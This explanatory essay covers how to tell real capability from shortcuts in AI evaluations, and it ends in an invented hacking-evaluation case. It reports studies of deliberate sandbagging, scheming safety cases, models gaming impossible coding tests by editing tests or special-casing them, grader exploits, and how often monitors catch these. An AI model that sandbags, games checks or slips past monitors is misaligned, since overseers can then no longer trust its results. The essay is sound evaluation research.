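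The formula for the expected score, *k* + (1 − *k*) × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *c*), leads to the same conclusion. Here competence settles a share *k* of the items, a shortcut settles a share *s* of the rest, and *c* is chance level. Since *s* cannot be negative,

*k* ≤ (score − *c*) ÷ (1 − *c*).

If a model scores 40% on a long test with four options per question, it used competence to answer at most about (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 20% of the items. For a score of 85%, the maximum is 80%, but the minimum is zero, because a model with no competence could get the same score by using a shortcut on 80% of the items and guessing on the rest.

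An evaluator can also ask how much more likely a result is for a model with the ability than for one without it. Suppose a model with the ability passes a test 95% of the time and one without it passes 5% of the time. The evaluator then finds a loophole that turns 60% of either model's failures into passes.

| Result | Able model | Unable model | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, no loophole | 95% | 5% | 19 to 1 for ability |
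| Pass, with loophole | 98% | 62% | 1.6 to 1 for ability |
| Failure, no loophole | 5% | 95% | 19 to 1 against ability |
| Failure, with loophole | 2% | 38% | 19 to 1 against ability |

With the loophole, a pass is almost no evidence of ability, while a failure remains equally strong evidence against it. But the unable model now fails only 38% of the time, so the evaluator can rule out the ability less often. The result also assumes that the loophole turns the same share of each model's failures into passes. If that share were 80% for the unable model and only 20% for the able one, a failure would count only about 5 to 1 against ability.

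### Failures without inability

Failure on a test without shortcuts often isn't good evidence of inability, although the argument so far has treated it that way. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, what a system knows or can do in principle, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) illustrates it with infants, who drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity but may just have poor control of their hands. Infants stare longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface, as if the floating object surprised them.

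In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) point out that good performance doesn't guarantee competence, and poor performance doesn't rule it out. A student can do well by cheating, and a competent student can do badly because of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers readily question whether a language model's successes show competence, but seldom question whether its failures show a lack of it.

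A shortcut can cause a model to fail a test as well as help it pass. BERT scored far below chance on the HANS items where the word-overlap heuristic gives the wrong answer, because it relied on that heuristic. Millière and Rathkopf describe another example from small transformers trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The networks had formed a general method, but answers they had memorised earlier interfered on new problems until further training removed them. A test during that period would have underestimated what the networks had learned.

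Weak prompting can have the same effect. In one study, people did better than language models at matching subjects with verbs in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model may be unable to answer in the format a test requires, yet show the relevant competence in the probabilities it gives to different completions. Reasoning models can also fail a problem under a low token limit and solve it under a higher one.

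A model may also refuse a harmful task. Harding and Sharadin argue that training on human preferences mostly changes how often a model attempts such a task, not whether it would succeed if it tried. Certain prompts, or a little further training, can bring the behaviour back. A refusal is therefore evidence about a safeguard, which a misuser may be able to get past.

Finally, a model may underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team built models that hid their abilities, and another tried to identify them among harmless ones. In the first phase, the second team studied transcripts, varied the prompts and examined the models' internal activity, but correctly classified only one model. The result is evidence that sandbagging is hard to detect, but it doesn't show that ordinary models sandbag, because researchers had made these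 models do so.

### Controls that hide a real ability

An evaluator who tries too hard to exclude shortcuts can also produce misleading failures. Millière and Rathkopf discuss a dispute about letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person. Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, so that knowing the usual order no longer helped. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly unless they can run code. People have to keep track of positions too, but they can look back at the scrambled alphabet.

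The control ruled out one explanation for success, but it also introduced a new possible reason for failure. The same can happen in a hacking test. Gekker and colleagues suggest making a task harder for a language model by using misleading variable names, such as those of unrelated cryptographic standards. A model that fails only because of these names may still find the flaw in ordinary code with accurate names. Offline tests can also hide an ability. Missing an ability matters most for a rule-out claim, because a developer may release the model based on that claim.

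Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability avoids both errors. They hold that a model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries", meaning only that aiming at the task best explains its output. They test for this by changing the question. If a prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?", the answer 57 is correct, but it would stay the same if 23 became 24, so the model is not adding. An evaluator should look for the conditions in which each model does best, discard the outputs that fail this test, and judge the model on the rest.

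Discarding outputs has a drawback, as METR found when it applied a similar rule to GPT-5.6 Sol. Harding and Sharadin likewise warn that the evidence becomes less reliable as fewer outputs remain. They also designed their definition for capabilities in general. Millière and Rathkopf say that a model with a giant table of memorised sums is not competent at addition, because it cannot handle new sums. A model with a similar table of working exploits would not be competent at hacking, but it would be dangerous until people had fixed every flaw those exploits target.

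### The lesson of the ape-language studies

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue for stricter controls in research on scheming, in which an AI model covertly and strategically pursues goals that people did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Her trainers took this as a new combination of words, but they did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

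The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped to show that the chimpanzee Nim could learn language, recorded and counted Nim's signs. On the videos he saw trainers unconsciously prompting the right signs, much as Hans's questioners had done. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. Nim may only have learned that more signing brought food sooner. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

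Firestone draws a different lesson from Nim. Chimpanzees may be unable to speak English merely because they have the wrong vocal tract. Sign language removed that obstacle, so Nim's failure to learn grammar was good evidence that he lacked the competence. Evaluators therefore need favourable test conditions before they use a failure to support a rule-out claim, though they still need controls before they use a success to support a rule-in claim.

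Summerfield and colleagues find the same weakness in a well-known paper on sandbagging, in which models gave wrong answers to hazardous questions after they were instructed or trained to do so. The result could be explained by models' ordinary tendency to follow instructions. This is a serious objection to claims about scheming. It matters much less for misuse, because a misuser also gives instructions and wants a model that does harmful work when told to.

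They also answer the objection that researchers should accept weaker evidence when the possible harm is catastrophic. In their view, letting the stakes influence how researchers assess evidence leads to groupthink and confirmation bias, and work that is not credible damages the whole field. They concede that models change every few months, so waiting for every possible control can make a study much less useful.

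A developer can accept this argument and still be cautious, because the stakes can affect the decision without affecting the estimate. Suppose missing a dangerous ability would be 50 times as bad as restricting a harmless model. If *p* is the probability that the model has the ability, restricting it is the better choice when 50*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 2%. Even the weak pass in the table, with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 to 1, would raise a probability of 1.5% to about 2.4%. That would justify restricting the model, although it wouldn't show that the model is dangerous.

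### Proxy tasks in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes a version called an inability argument, which is a rule-out claim that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Evaluators can't test this by letting a model attack a power grid, so the evidence comes from proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that should predict performance on the dangerous one.

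*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through such an argument for cyberattacks. It starts with a threat in which a model helps someone without technical expertise find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. It then uses two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one for discovering vulnerabilities and one for exploiting them. The danger threshold is the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, which evaluators would ideally establish by testing people who have only internet search. The tasks are adequate proxies if scoring below the threshold on either set implies that this threat is of no concern.

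Under that standard, the only question is whether a failure is reassuring. A shortcut that raises scores makes the argument harder to complete but does not make its conclusion less safe. The word "either" works for an attack that requires both discovery and exploitation, but a low discovery score would not rule out an attack that starts from a published vulnerability, because the attacker can skip discovery.

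Goemans and colleagues list several ways the argument can fail. Commercial pressure may lead evaluators to choose tasks that the model does badly on. Evaluators may put too little effort into prompts, tools and fine-tuning, or the model may be sandbagging. Fine-tuning on successful solutions should reveal many hidden abilities, but a government with a private collection of vulnerabilities may have better training examples than the evaluator. Goemans and colleagues recommend setting the threshold low enough to leave a margin for this.

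In 2024 they considered sandbagging very unlikely in current models and less relevant to misuse. It matters more when the model itself is the threat. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that a model too weak at hacking to help a skilled person do harm probably could not do harm by hacking on its own either. Developers could then reuse their misuse tests, but they would also have to look for signs of sandbagging, for instance by checking whether scores follow the trend expected from earlier models.

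*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines in detail DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. DeepMind reasoned that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert, and cited Gemini's poor results on proxy tasks. The outside reviewers asked how much more likely those results were if the model lacked these abilities than if it had them. They found moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show the abilities on these tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. They also found no proof that the model had not sandbagged.

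Barrett and colleagues also doubted that severe harm requires such stealth. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million, though nobody had hidden anything. If a model could do similar damage without stealth, even an accurate low stealth score would not rule that damage out. The reviewers judged DeepMind's case by the standards for supporting a deployment decision, though it was unclear whether DeepMind had used it that way.

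*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using data to check the link between proxy and target. Researchers would measure how similar tasks are, then apply a proxy's results more widely only if it predicts results on other tasks within a set range of similarity, for example with an R² above 0.25. That is a low bar, since such a proxy could leave almost three-quarters of the variation in those results unexplained.

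The table lists common claims and whether an evaluator has to exclude each shortcut before making them.

| Claim | Shortcut or other influence | Must the evaluator exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model can supply hazardous knowledge | Recalling the facts or protocol from training | No |
| The model can supply hazardous knowledge | Recalling the answer key, or choosing by length or phrasing | Yes |
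| The model can help attack systems with a known flaw | Looking up a published exploit | No, but compare with an attacker who has only a search engine |
| The model can help attack systems with a known flaw | Copying the flag, or tricking the grader | Yes |
| The model can discover new flaws | Recalling the flaw or looking it up | Yes |
| The model schemes without being told to | Following an instruction or hint in the prompt | Yes |
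| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Any shortcut that can only raise the score | No |
| The model lacks a dangerous ability | A misleading heuristic, weak prompting, refusal, sandbagging or an unrealistic restriction | Yes |

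## Which comparisons show that a shortcut is not at work?

A control condition can show whether a model used a shortcut only if the shortcut and the target competence would produce different results. For example, rewording the questions but not the answer options can't distinguish a model that always picks the longest option from one that knows the subject, because both will give the same answers as before.

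The choice of control also affects how clear the result is. In an earlier example, two models each got 70 of 100 four-option questions right, the first by knowing 60 answers and the second by picking the longest option, which was correct in 60 questions. Making all the options equally long lowers the second model's score to about 25%. If the evaluator instead makes a wrong option the longest in those 60 questions, the second model gets all of them wrong and guesses about 10 of the other 40 correctly. Its score of about 10% is well below the 25% expected from chance, so ignorance alone can't explain it. The first model scores about 70% with either control.

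As before, competence settles a share *k* of the items, the shortcut settles a share *s* of the rest, and *c* is chance level. The score then falls by

- (1 − *k*) × *s* × (1 − *c*) if the evaluator removes the cue, and
- (1 − *k*) × *s* if the evaluator makes the cue point to a wrong answer.

Both formulas assume that a model uses its competence whenever it can. But a model that can work out the answer may still pick the longest option, and so fail items where that cue is misleading. A low score on such items therefore shows that the model relied on the cue, but doesn't show that it lacked the ability to answer correctly.

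### Leaving out part of the item

A partial-input baseline is the score a model gets when each test item is missing a part that should be necessary, such as the premise or the question. The evaluator trains or prompts a model on what remains and compares its score with chance and with the score for always giving the most common answer. If the baseline is no higher than either, the remaining part probably contains no cue that this particular model could find.

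A test item may still contain a shortcut when neither of its parts does alone, as Feng and colleagues pointed out in 2019. For example, the answer in a yes/no reading test might be "yes" whenever the passage and the question begin with the same letter, and "no" otherwise. Both partial-input baselines would score at chance, but a model that compared the two letters would get every item right. Word overlap between a premise and a hypothesis is a real cue of this kind. To look for such cues, an evaluator can give a simple classifier only crude features of both parts, such as the number of words they share.

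A high score from a baseline that sees only part of each item doesn't prove that a model ignored the rest. In 2022, Srikanth and Rudinger edited premises and showed that models still used them despite a strong cue in the hypothesis. To check a suspected cue, Ravuru and Srivastava take items where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. They compare how often a model gives that label on these items and on items without the cue. Only cues that pass this screen go on to a more resource-intensive test, in which a language model edits them out. Ravuru and Srivastava found no cue that their classifiers exploited in two sentiment datasets.

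Some benchmark makers delete every question that a baseline answers correctly, which can seem to remove more shortcuts than it does. If 1,000 four-option questions contain no cues, a baseline that sees only the options still gets about 250 right by luck. Its recorded answers score 0% on the remaining 750, but only because the filter removed every question it got right. A new baseline would score about 25% both before and after the filtering.

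Removing the items that a model can solve when it sees the whole item also biases comparisons. Suppose models A and B can each solve 600 of 1,000 items, including 450 that both can solve. If the test's makers delete every item A can solve, A scores 0% on the remaining 400 and B scores 37.5%, although the two were equally good on the full set. Evaluators can reduce this bias by rewriting items to remove the cue, or by flagging the scores of any model used to select the items.

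### Matched pairs and contrast sets

A matched pair is two items that differ in one way, which either changes the right answer or removes a suspected cue. In 2020 Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets, in which people who know a benchmark well make small edits to its items, usually changing the right answer. A model that relies on a cue the edit left in place will tend to repeat its old answer. Evaluators can measure how often a model gets every version of an item right, as well as its average score.

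Researchers can check whether a comparison detects shortcuts by planting one themselves. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) did this with HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, using models that do part of their reasoning in internal states instead of words. Models trained without a planted cue scored slightly above 60% whether the cue in the test pointed to the right answer or a wrong one. Models trained with a cue that pointed to the right answer scored close to 100% when it still did so in the test, 13% on the original questions, and almost 0% when it pointed to a wrong answer. An evaluator who had tested only with the cue pointing to the right answer would have ranked the worse models higher.

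### Items where the cautious answer is wrong

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most language models said "walk", even though the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that answering "drive" is weak evidence of understanding. A model may have noticed the unstated constraint, or it may simply treat driving as the safe answer. Asking the same question about someone who is only going to buy a gift card can distinguish these explanations, because the car is no longer needed and a model that treats driving as safe would still say "drive".

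Li, Zhang and colleagues built 100 pairs on this principle. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" means the object no longer needs special transport. They kept a pair only if at least four of five raters agreed on the right action in each version and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. The table shows the percentage of right answers for some of the ten models they tested.

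| Model | Constraint applies | Constraint removed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 88 | 94 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96 | 88 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 83 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82 | 91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 69 | 81 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 61 | 71 |
| Human raters | 96 | 90 | 93 |

All ten models did worse when the constraint was absent. Claude Opus 4.6 came first on the items where the constraint applies, but fourth on the average. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep.

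Tests with only one kind of item can also make a useless fix look good. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most important resource was missing hardly changed its accuracy where the constraint applied, but the model chose the constraint-heavy action 31 percentage points more often where there was no constraint. A safety test likewise needs both hazardous and harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would get full marks if every request were hazardous.

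Matched pairs can mislead when the edit changes more than one thing. In an earlier set by the same team, only 4 of 100 audited pairs were close enough to count as minimal. In the new set, the researchers also tested whether adding words has an effect regardless of what the words say. One version of the couch item adds that the couch is too heavy to carry, while another adds an equally long remark about its grey cover. The irrelevant remarks made almost no difference, so the content of the relevant ones produced the gains.

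Grading errors can also invalidate a paired comparison. When Li, Zhang and colleagues gave a language model the same grading notes for both versions in a pair, and those notes included the constraint, the model marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong on items where the constraint did not apply. With notes that contained only the question, the correct answer and the response, it graded all 480 responses correctly.

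Two versions of a question may not be enough to show how a model decides, so the researchers varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. A model that took into account that the car has to be at the car wash should prefer driving at any distance. In all seven models, the preference for walking weakened as the distance grew, much as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. GPT-OSS-120B gave the right answer at 100 metres mainly because it had little preference for walking anywhere.

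### What 200 matched pairs can show

To illustrate how to analyse matched pairs, suppose a model answers 200 original items and a twin of each with the suspected cue removed.

| | Twin right | Twin wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 110 | 50 |
| Original wrong | 14 | 26 |

The model scores 160 ÷ 200 = 80% on the originals and 124 ÷ 200 = 62% on the twins, a difference of 18 points. Only the pairs with one right and one wrong answer contribute to it: (50 − 14) ÷ 200 = 0.18. If *b* is the number of pairs where only the original is right, *c* now stands for the number where only the twin is right, and *n* is the number of pairs, the standard error is

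√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n* = √(64 − 36² ÷ 200) ÷ 200 = 0.038.

The 95% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 10.6 to 25.4 points. Treating the two sets of answers as unrelated would give a wider interval, 9.3 to 26.7, because it ignores that an easy item usually has an easy twin.

The model evidently does worse on the twins, but this doesn't prove that it used the cue on 18% of the items. The twins may be harder, and a model that answers somewhat randomly will sometimes get only one version right. The 14 pairs where the model got only the twin right suggest that some of its answers were random. The evaluator can estimate both effects by testing the model on a second set of twins, with equally large edits that leave the cue in place. If scores fall by 5 points on those, the cue may account for about 13 of the 18 points.

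The calculation also assumes that the pairs are independent. If the evaluator wrote ten variants of each of 20 scenarios, one badly written scenario can affect ten pairs, and the interval will probably be too narrow. Li, Zhang and colleagues handle repeated answers to the same scenario by resampling whole scenarios at random, with replacement. They recalculate the result 10,000 times and take the interval from the spread of those results.

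To show that a shortcut is not at work, an evaluator needs a small difference and a narrow confidence interval. If a model answered 8 of the 200 pairs correctly only in the original and 6 only in the twin, the difference would be 1 point, with an interval from about −2.7 to 4.7. The evaluator could then conclude that this cue probably adds no more than about 5 points. With 20 pairs, one correct only in the original and one only in the twin, the difference would be zero, but the interval would extend roughly 14 points either way. That result is not statistically significant, but it doesn't rule out a large effect.

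### Renaming and recoding

An evaluator who suspects that a model is recalling answers can replace the names, numbers or symbols in an item while keeping its logic. A memorised answer should then fail. Changing the order of the statements can expose other shortcuts. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that treated arithmetic operations as if their order did not matter. These models did well on problems with a fixed layout, but their performance collapsed when researchers shuffled the premises.

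Recoding can make an item harder for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, as the dispute over scrambled alphabets showed. To check for this, evaluators can also recode new items that the model cannot have memorised. If recoding lowers scores by 12 points on old items and 2 on new ones, unfamiliar names explain only a small part of the 12-point drop. Chen and colleagues made this comparison when they disguised software projects.

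*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues, 2026) gave models the rules of fictional languages but no example outputs. The rules conflicted with common patterns in text, so a model that only continued familiar patterns would tend to break them. Each rule was clearly followed by at least one model, most models followed most of the rules, and some translations matched the answer key exactly.

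Successes in such a test are much more informative than failures. A model is very unlikely to match a long, unusual translation exactly by relying on familiar wording, but it may fail simply because the rules were hard to apply. Zimmerman and colleagues therefore present their results as proof that models can work from the meaning of an instruction, not as evidence that models understand language as people do.

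### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

An evaluator can also make an honest pass impossible, so that any pass exposes a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) did this by making the tests in programming tasks contradict the instructions. In "one-off" tasks, one expected result was changed, for example from 2 to 3. "Conflicting" tasks kept the correct check and added another that contradicted it. The agents could read and edit the tests, but were instructed not to edit them and to stop if they found a flaw.

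A language model wrote the altered tests, so some might not have been impossible. For tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the researchers ran the altered tests on the original repair and on the unchanged code, and discarded any test that either version passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones, and 349 tasks remained after further checks. They could not do the same for 103 programming problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, because it has no standard solutions.

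GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, counted how often a function had run, or created an object that evaluated as equal to whatever the test compared it with.

These rates depend heavily on the conditions. Rewording the prompt lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, but did not significantly change scores on the ordinary tasks. Letting agents stop and request human help lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%. An evaluator should therefore run impossible tasks with the same prompt, tools and access as the real test.

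The pass rate on impossible tasks also doesn't show how many ordinary passes came from shortcuts. A model that passes 54% of impossible tasks may solve most possible ones without shortcuts. A low rate doesn't rule out other shortcuts. An agent that remembers or looks up the original repair would fail an impossible task, because the altered tests reject that repair.

Because every pass on an impossible task is illegitimate, evaluators can also use these tasks to measure how many such passes a monitoring system catches. Zhong and colleagues found that two language models acting as monitors caught 86–89% of them on LiveCodeBench, but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one pass that the monitors missed, Claude Opus 4.1 kept an outdated setting that the task required it to replace, and justified this as compatibility with older software.

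### Agents that do nothing

A simple check on an agent test is to run an agent that takes no action. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried this on τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The do-nothing agent passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, where an agent running on GPT-4o had passed 35%.

Some customers request things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. In these cases the grader checks that the booking database has not changed, so an agent that never opens the database passes, just as the cautious response was enough with the car wash. Pairing each forbidden request with a permitted one would distinguish an agent that knows the ticket rules from one that does nothing.

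Reporting the forbidden and permitted requests separately avoids the errors that would come from subtracting 38 points from every agent's score. A real agent may refuse a forbidden request because it has read the rules, or may mistakenly change the ticket and fail a task that the do-nothing agent passes.

Another trivial agent, which prints the whole database, passes a further 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks on τ-bench, because the grader only searches its reply for the right text. But an agent this simple cannot reveal loopholes that take skill to find. In SWE-Lancer, another programming benchmark, the tests are in a password-protected archive, but an agent can overwrite them without the password. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% this way without completing any tasks.

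They also recommend the opposite check, which is to run a program that carries out a known correct solution. If the program fails, the task or the grader is broken, and a model's failure means little. Cybench includes such solutions for all its tasks. But according to Zhu and colleagues, neither Cybench nor SWE-bench Verified reported results for trivial agents.

### Random labels for classifiers inside a model

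Evaluators with access to a model's internal states can look there for signs of a capability. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from those states, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. But given enough examples, the probe may take a shortcut of its own by memorising which words are usually nouns, even if the model represents nothing about grammar.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed training a second probe of the same design on random labels. They assigned each word one of 45 grammatical tags at random and used that tag wherever the word appeared. These labels contain no grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They defined

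selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

A linear probe on the language model ELMo identified 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones, a gap (or selectivity) of 26.0 points. A larger probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The larger probe's slightly higher accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo, because the probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones. The control also changed the comparison between ELMo's layers, since probes were 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer than on the second but 5.4 points more selective on the second.

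Random labels don't always make a fair comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best way to solve the control is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that one kind of probe got 74.48% of the random tags right, which made it look like the least selective of those compared, although another test of the same probes had suggested the opposite. The results may conflict because a model's internal states can help a probe learn even random labels, contrary to the control's assumption.

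An evaluator can avoid some of these problems by designing the random labels so that a particular shortcut still predicts them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a written chain of reasoning would lead to a right answer when inserted into the model. States from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had detected more than position.

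*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) interprets high selectivity as a sign that the model's states encode the property. But a model may encode a property without using it to answer. To test whether the model uses the property, researchers have to change the internal state and see whether the answer changes, as they did when they switched off induction heads.

### Can a model chain two facts without writing down the steps?

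Research on two-step questions shows how several controls work together. One such question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model can answer by recalling that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year. If it writes these steps down, an evaluator can follow them. Researchers also want to know whether models can combine the facts internally and answer immediately, because people could not monitor that reasoning by reading it.

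A correct answer alone doesn't show that a model combined the facts. Johansson is American, so training text often mentions her with the United States, and a model may have learned to link them directly. It may also guess the United States because that country has hosted the Games several times. A model can use either method without knowing her year of birth.

SOCRATES, a test from 2024, was an attempt to exclude both shortcuts. Its makers took four steps:

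1. They asked about each fact separately and counted a two-step question only if the model knew both facts.
2. They excluded questions where the first item (here, Johansson) and the answer might have appeared together in training text, using public text collections as a stand-in for data that developers do not publish.
3. They removed questions that a model could guess from only part of the wording.
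4. They measured how often the model answered the remaining questions correctly without writing down the intermediate step.

The second step matters most. If no training document mentions both the person and the answer, a model almost certainly hasn't learned a direct link from seeing them together, so it has to use the year to reach the answer or guess. The third step applies a partial-input baseline to individual questions. Without the first step, a model that had never learned Johansson's birth year would seem unable to combine facts.

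The best models of the time answered about 80% of the questions correctly when the missing link was a country, but only about 5% when it was a year. An average over all the questions would have hidden this difference. The exclusions have drawbacks. A search of public text can miss documents in a developer's private data. Pairs that never appear together are also likely to involve obscure people or places, and a model may recall facts about them less reliably.

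Comparing a controlled test with an uncontrolled one shows how much shortcuts may contribute. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that leading models could answer some questions about real people and places without writing down the steps. These questions were only partly controlled, so memorised answers could explain some of the successes. In a stricter test, the researchers trained four models on invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and then asked where Russ's spouse was born.

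The models knew the separate facts and could usually combine them when they wrote down the steps, but they scored at chance level when they had to answer immediately. Despite this failure, further experiments indicated that the earlier successes on real-world questions did not all come from shortcuts. The models succeeded when both invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. They also often succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real. For example, after learning that Python was the favourite programming language of Kevin, an invented person, they could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language.

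The result with Kevin is better evidence of reasoning because no document linked Kevin to Python's creator. When both facts appear in one document, a model might learn a direct link from Russ to Showing, which is the shortcut that SOCRATES excludes. Balesni and colleagues conclude that a model can pass tests on real facts without reasoning, and that artificial training can make a model fail even when it is capable of reasoning.

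In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) combined real facts that text seldom connects, for example by asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium. Always giving the most common answer would score below 5%, because the questions have so many possible answers. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while GPT-4, a much older model, got 9.7% and 3.9%.

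Adding the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%, although the numbers gave the model only more text to process and no information. Greenblatt could not switch off the model's reasoning. He counted any response that came with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the service returning the text. A test of reasoning without written steps therefore has to exclude hidden written reasoning as well as memorised answers.

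Smaller models still do poorly on even simple versions. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years, three statements that someone else was born in the same year as one of them, and a question about one of those other people. The best models, with 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion tokens of training, scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for chance. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage. The facts were in the prompt, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the failures.

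## How should a dangerous-capability evaluation be built and reported?

Evaluators need to prepare most of the controls against shortcuts before they get access to the model. Good matched pairs take weeks to write, and an evaluator who picks a scoring rule after seeing the results may pick the one that gives the expected answer. The following invented case shows one workable order of steps. A developer is about to release a model called Larch, and an outside evaluator has to judge whether it would make hacking dangerously easy.

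### The claim and the threshold

The evaluator writes that a person without security training could not use Larch to discover unknown flaws in the small network programs that clinics and town councils run. This claim specifies the attacker, the target and the ability, whereas "Larch is not good at hacking" is too vague to test. It is also a rule-out claim, so the evaluator has to worry about missing a real ability as well as about shortcuts.

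The claim also needs a numerical threshold. In a trial, people with no security training and only a search engine solve 4% of the tasks. Security specialists judge that a 20% success rate would be a serious concern, so the evaluator adopts that as the danger threshold. Because the threshold is a judgement, the evaluator records the reasons for it before testing Larch.

Nine countries and the European Union run the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes. Its *Best Practice* (2026) recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring and test its components separately. For example, Larch might find a flaw but fail to exploit it, so the evaluator records the result for each step. A model that only finds flaws could still help an attacker who gets the exploit from someone else.

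### Which routes to a pass would an attacker have?

Each task contains a hidden flag, as in Cybench. Before anyone writes a task, the evaluator lists the ways an agent could get the flag and asks whether a real attacker could use each one.

| Route to the flag | Open to a real attacker? | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Reading manuals and using standard analysis tools | Yes | Allows it, through a list of permitted sites |
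| Recalling or looking up the flaw | No, because the claim concerns unknown flaws | Writes new programs and never publishes them |
| Reading the flag in a leftover file | No, because real targets contain no flag | Cleans the test environment and counts such passes as failures |
| Tricking the grader | No | Checks the grader and counts such passes as failures |
| Following a telling comment beside the flaw | Rarely | Removes such comments |

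For a claim about attacks on known flaws, the second row would change, and the agent could read published reports.

### Private tasks and repaired twins

Security engineers write 64 small programs, each with one planted flaw. They also make a twin of each program, identical except that the flaw is repaired. An attack on the planted flaw must fail on the twin. If an agent still gets the flag from a twin, it has either used a leak or found a flaw that the engineers overlooked. Finding an overlooked flaw is the ability being tested, so a person has to read the transcript before calling the pass a shortcut.

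Evaluators also have to adjust prompts, tools and token limits to get a model's best performance, a process called elicitation. If they tune these settings on the same tasks they use for the final score, the settings may suit those tasks unusually well. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a starting point, it suggests using two to five tasks for exploration, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap.

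With about 60 private tasks, that split would leave only 12 to 18 for the final score. The Network describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, so the evaluator tunes the settings on public hacking tasks and saves the private ones for the final run. But settings that work well on competition puzzles may not suit the private programs, in which case the test would underestimate what a determined attacker could get out of Larch.

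### Trial runs before Larch arrives

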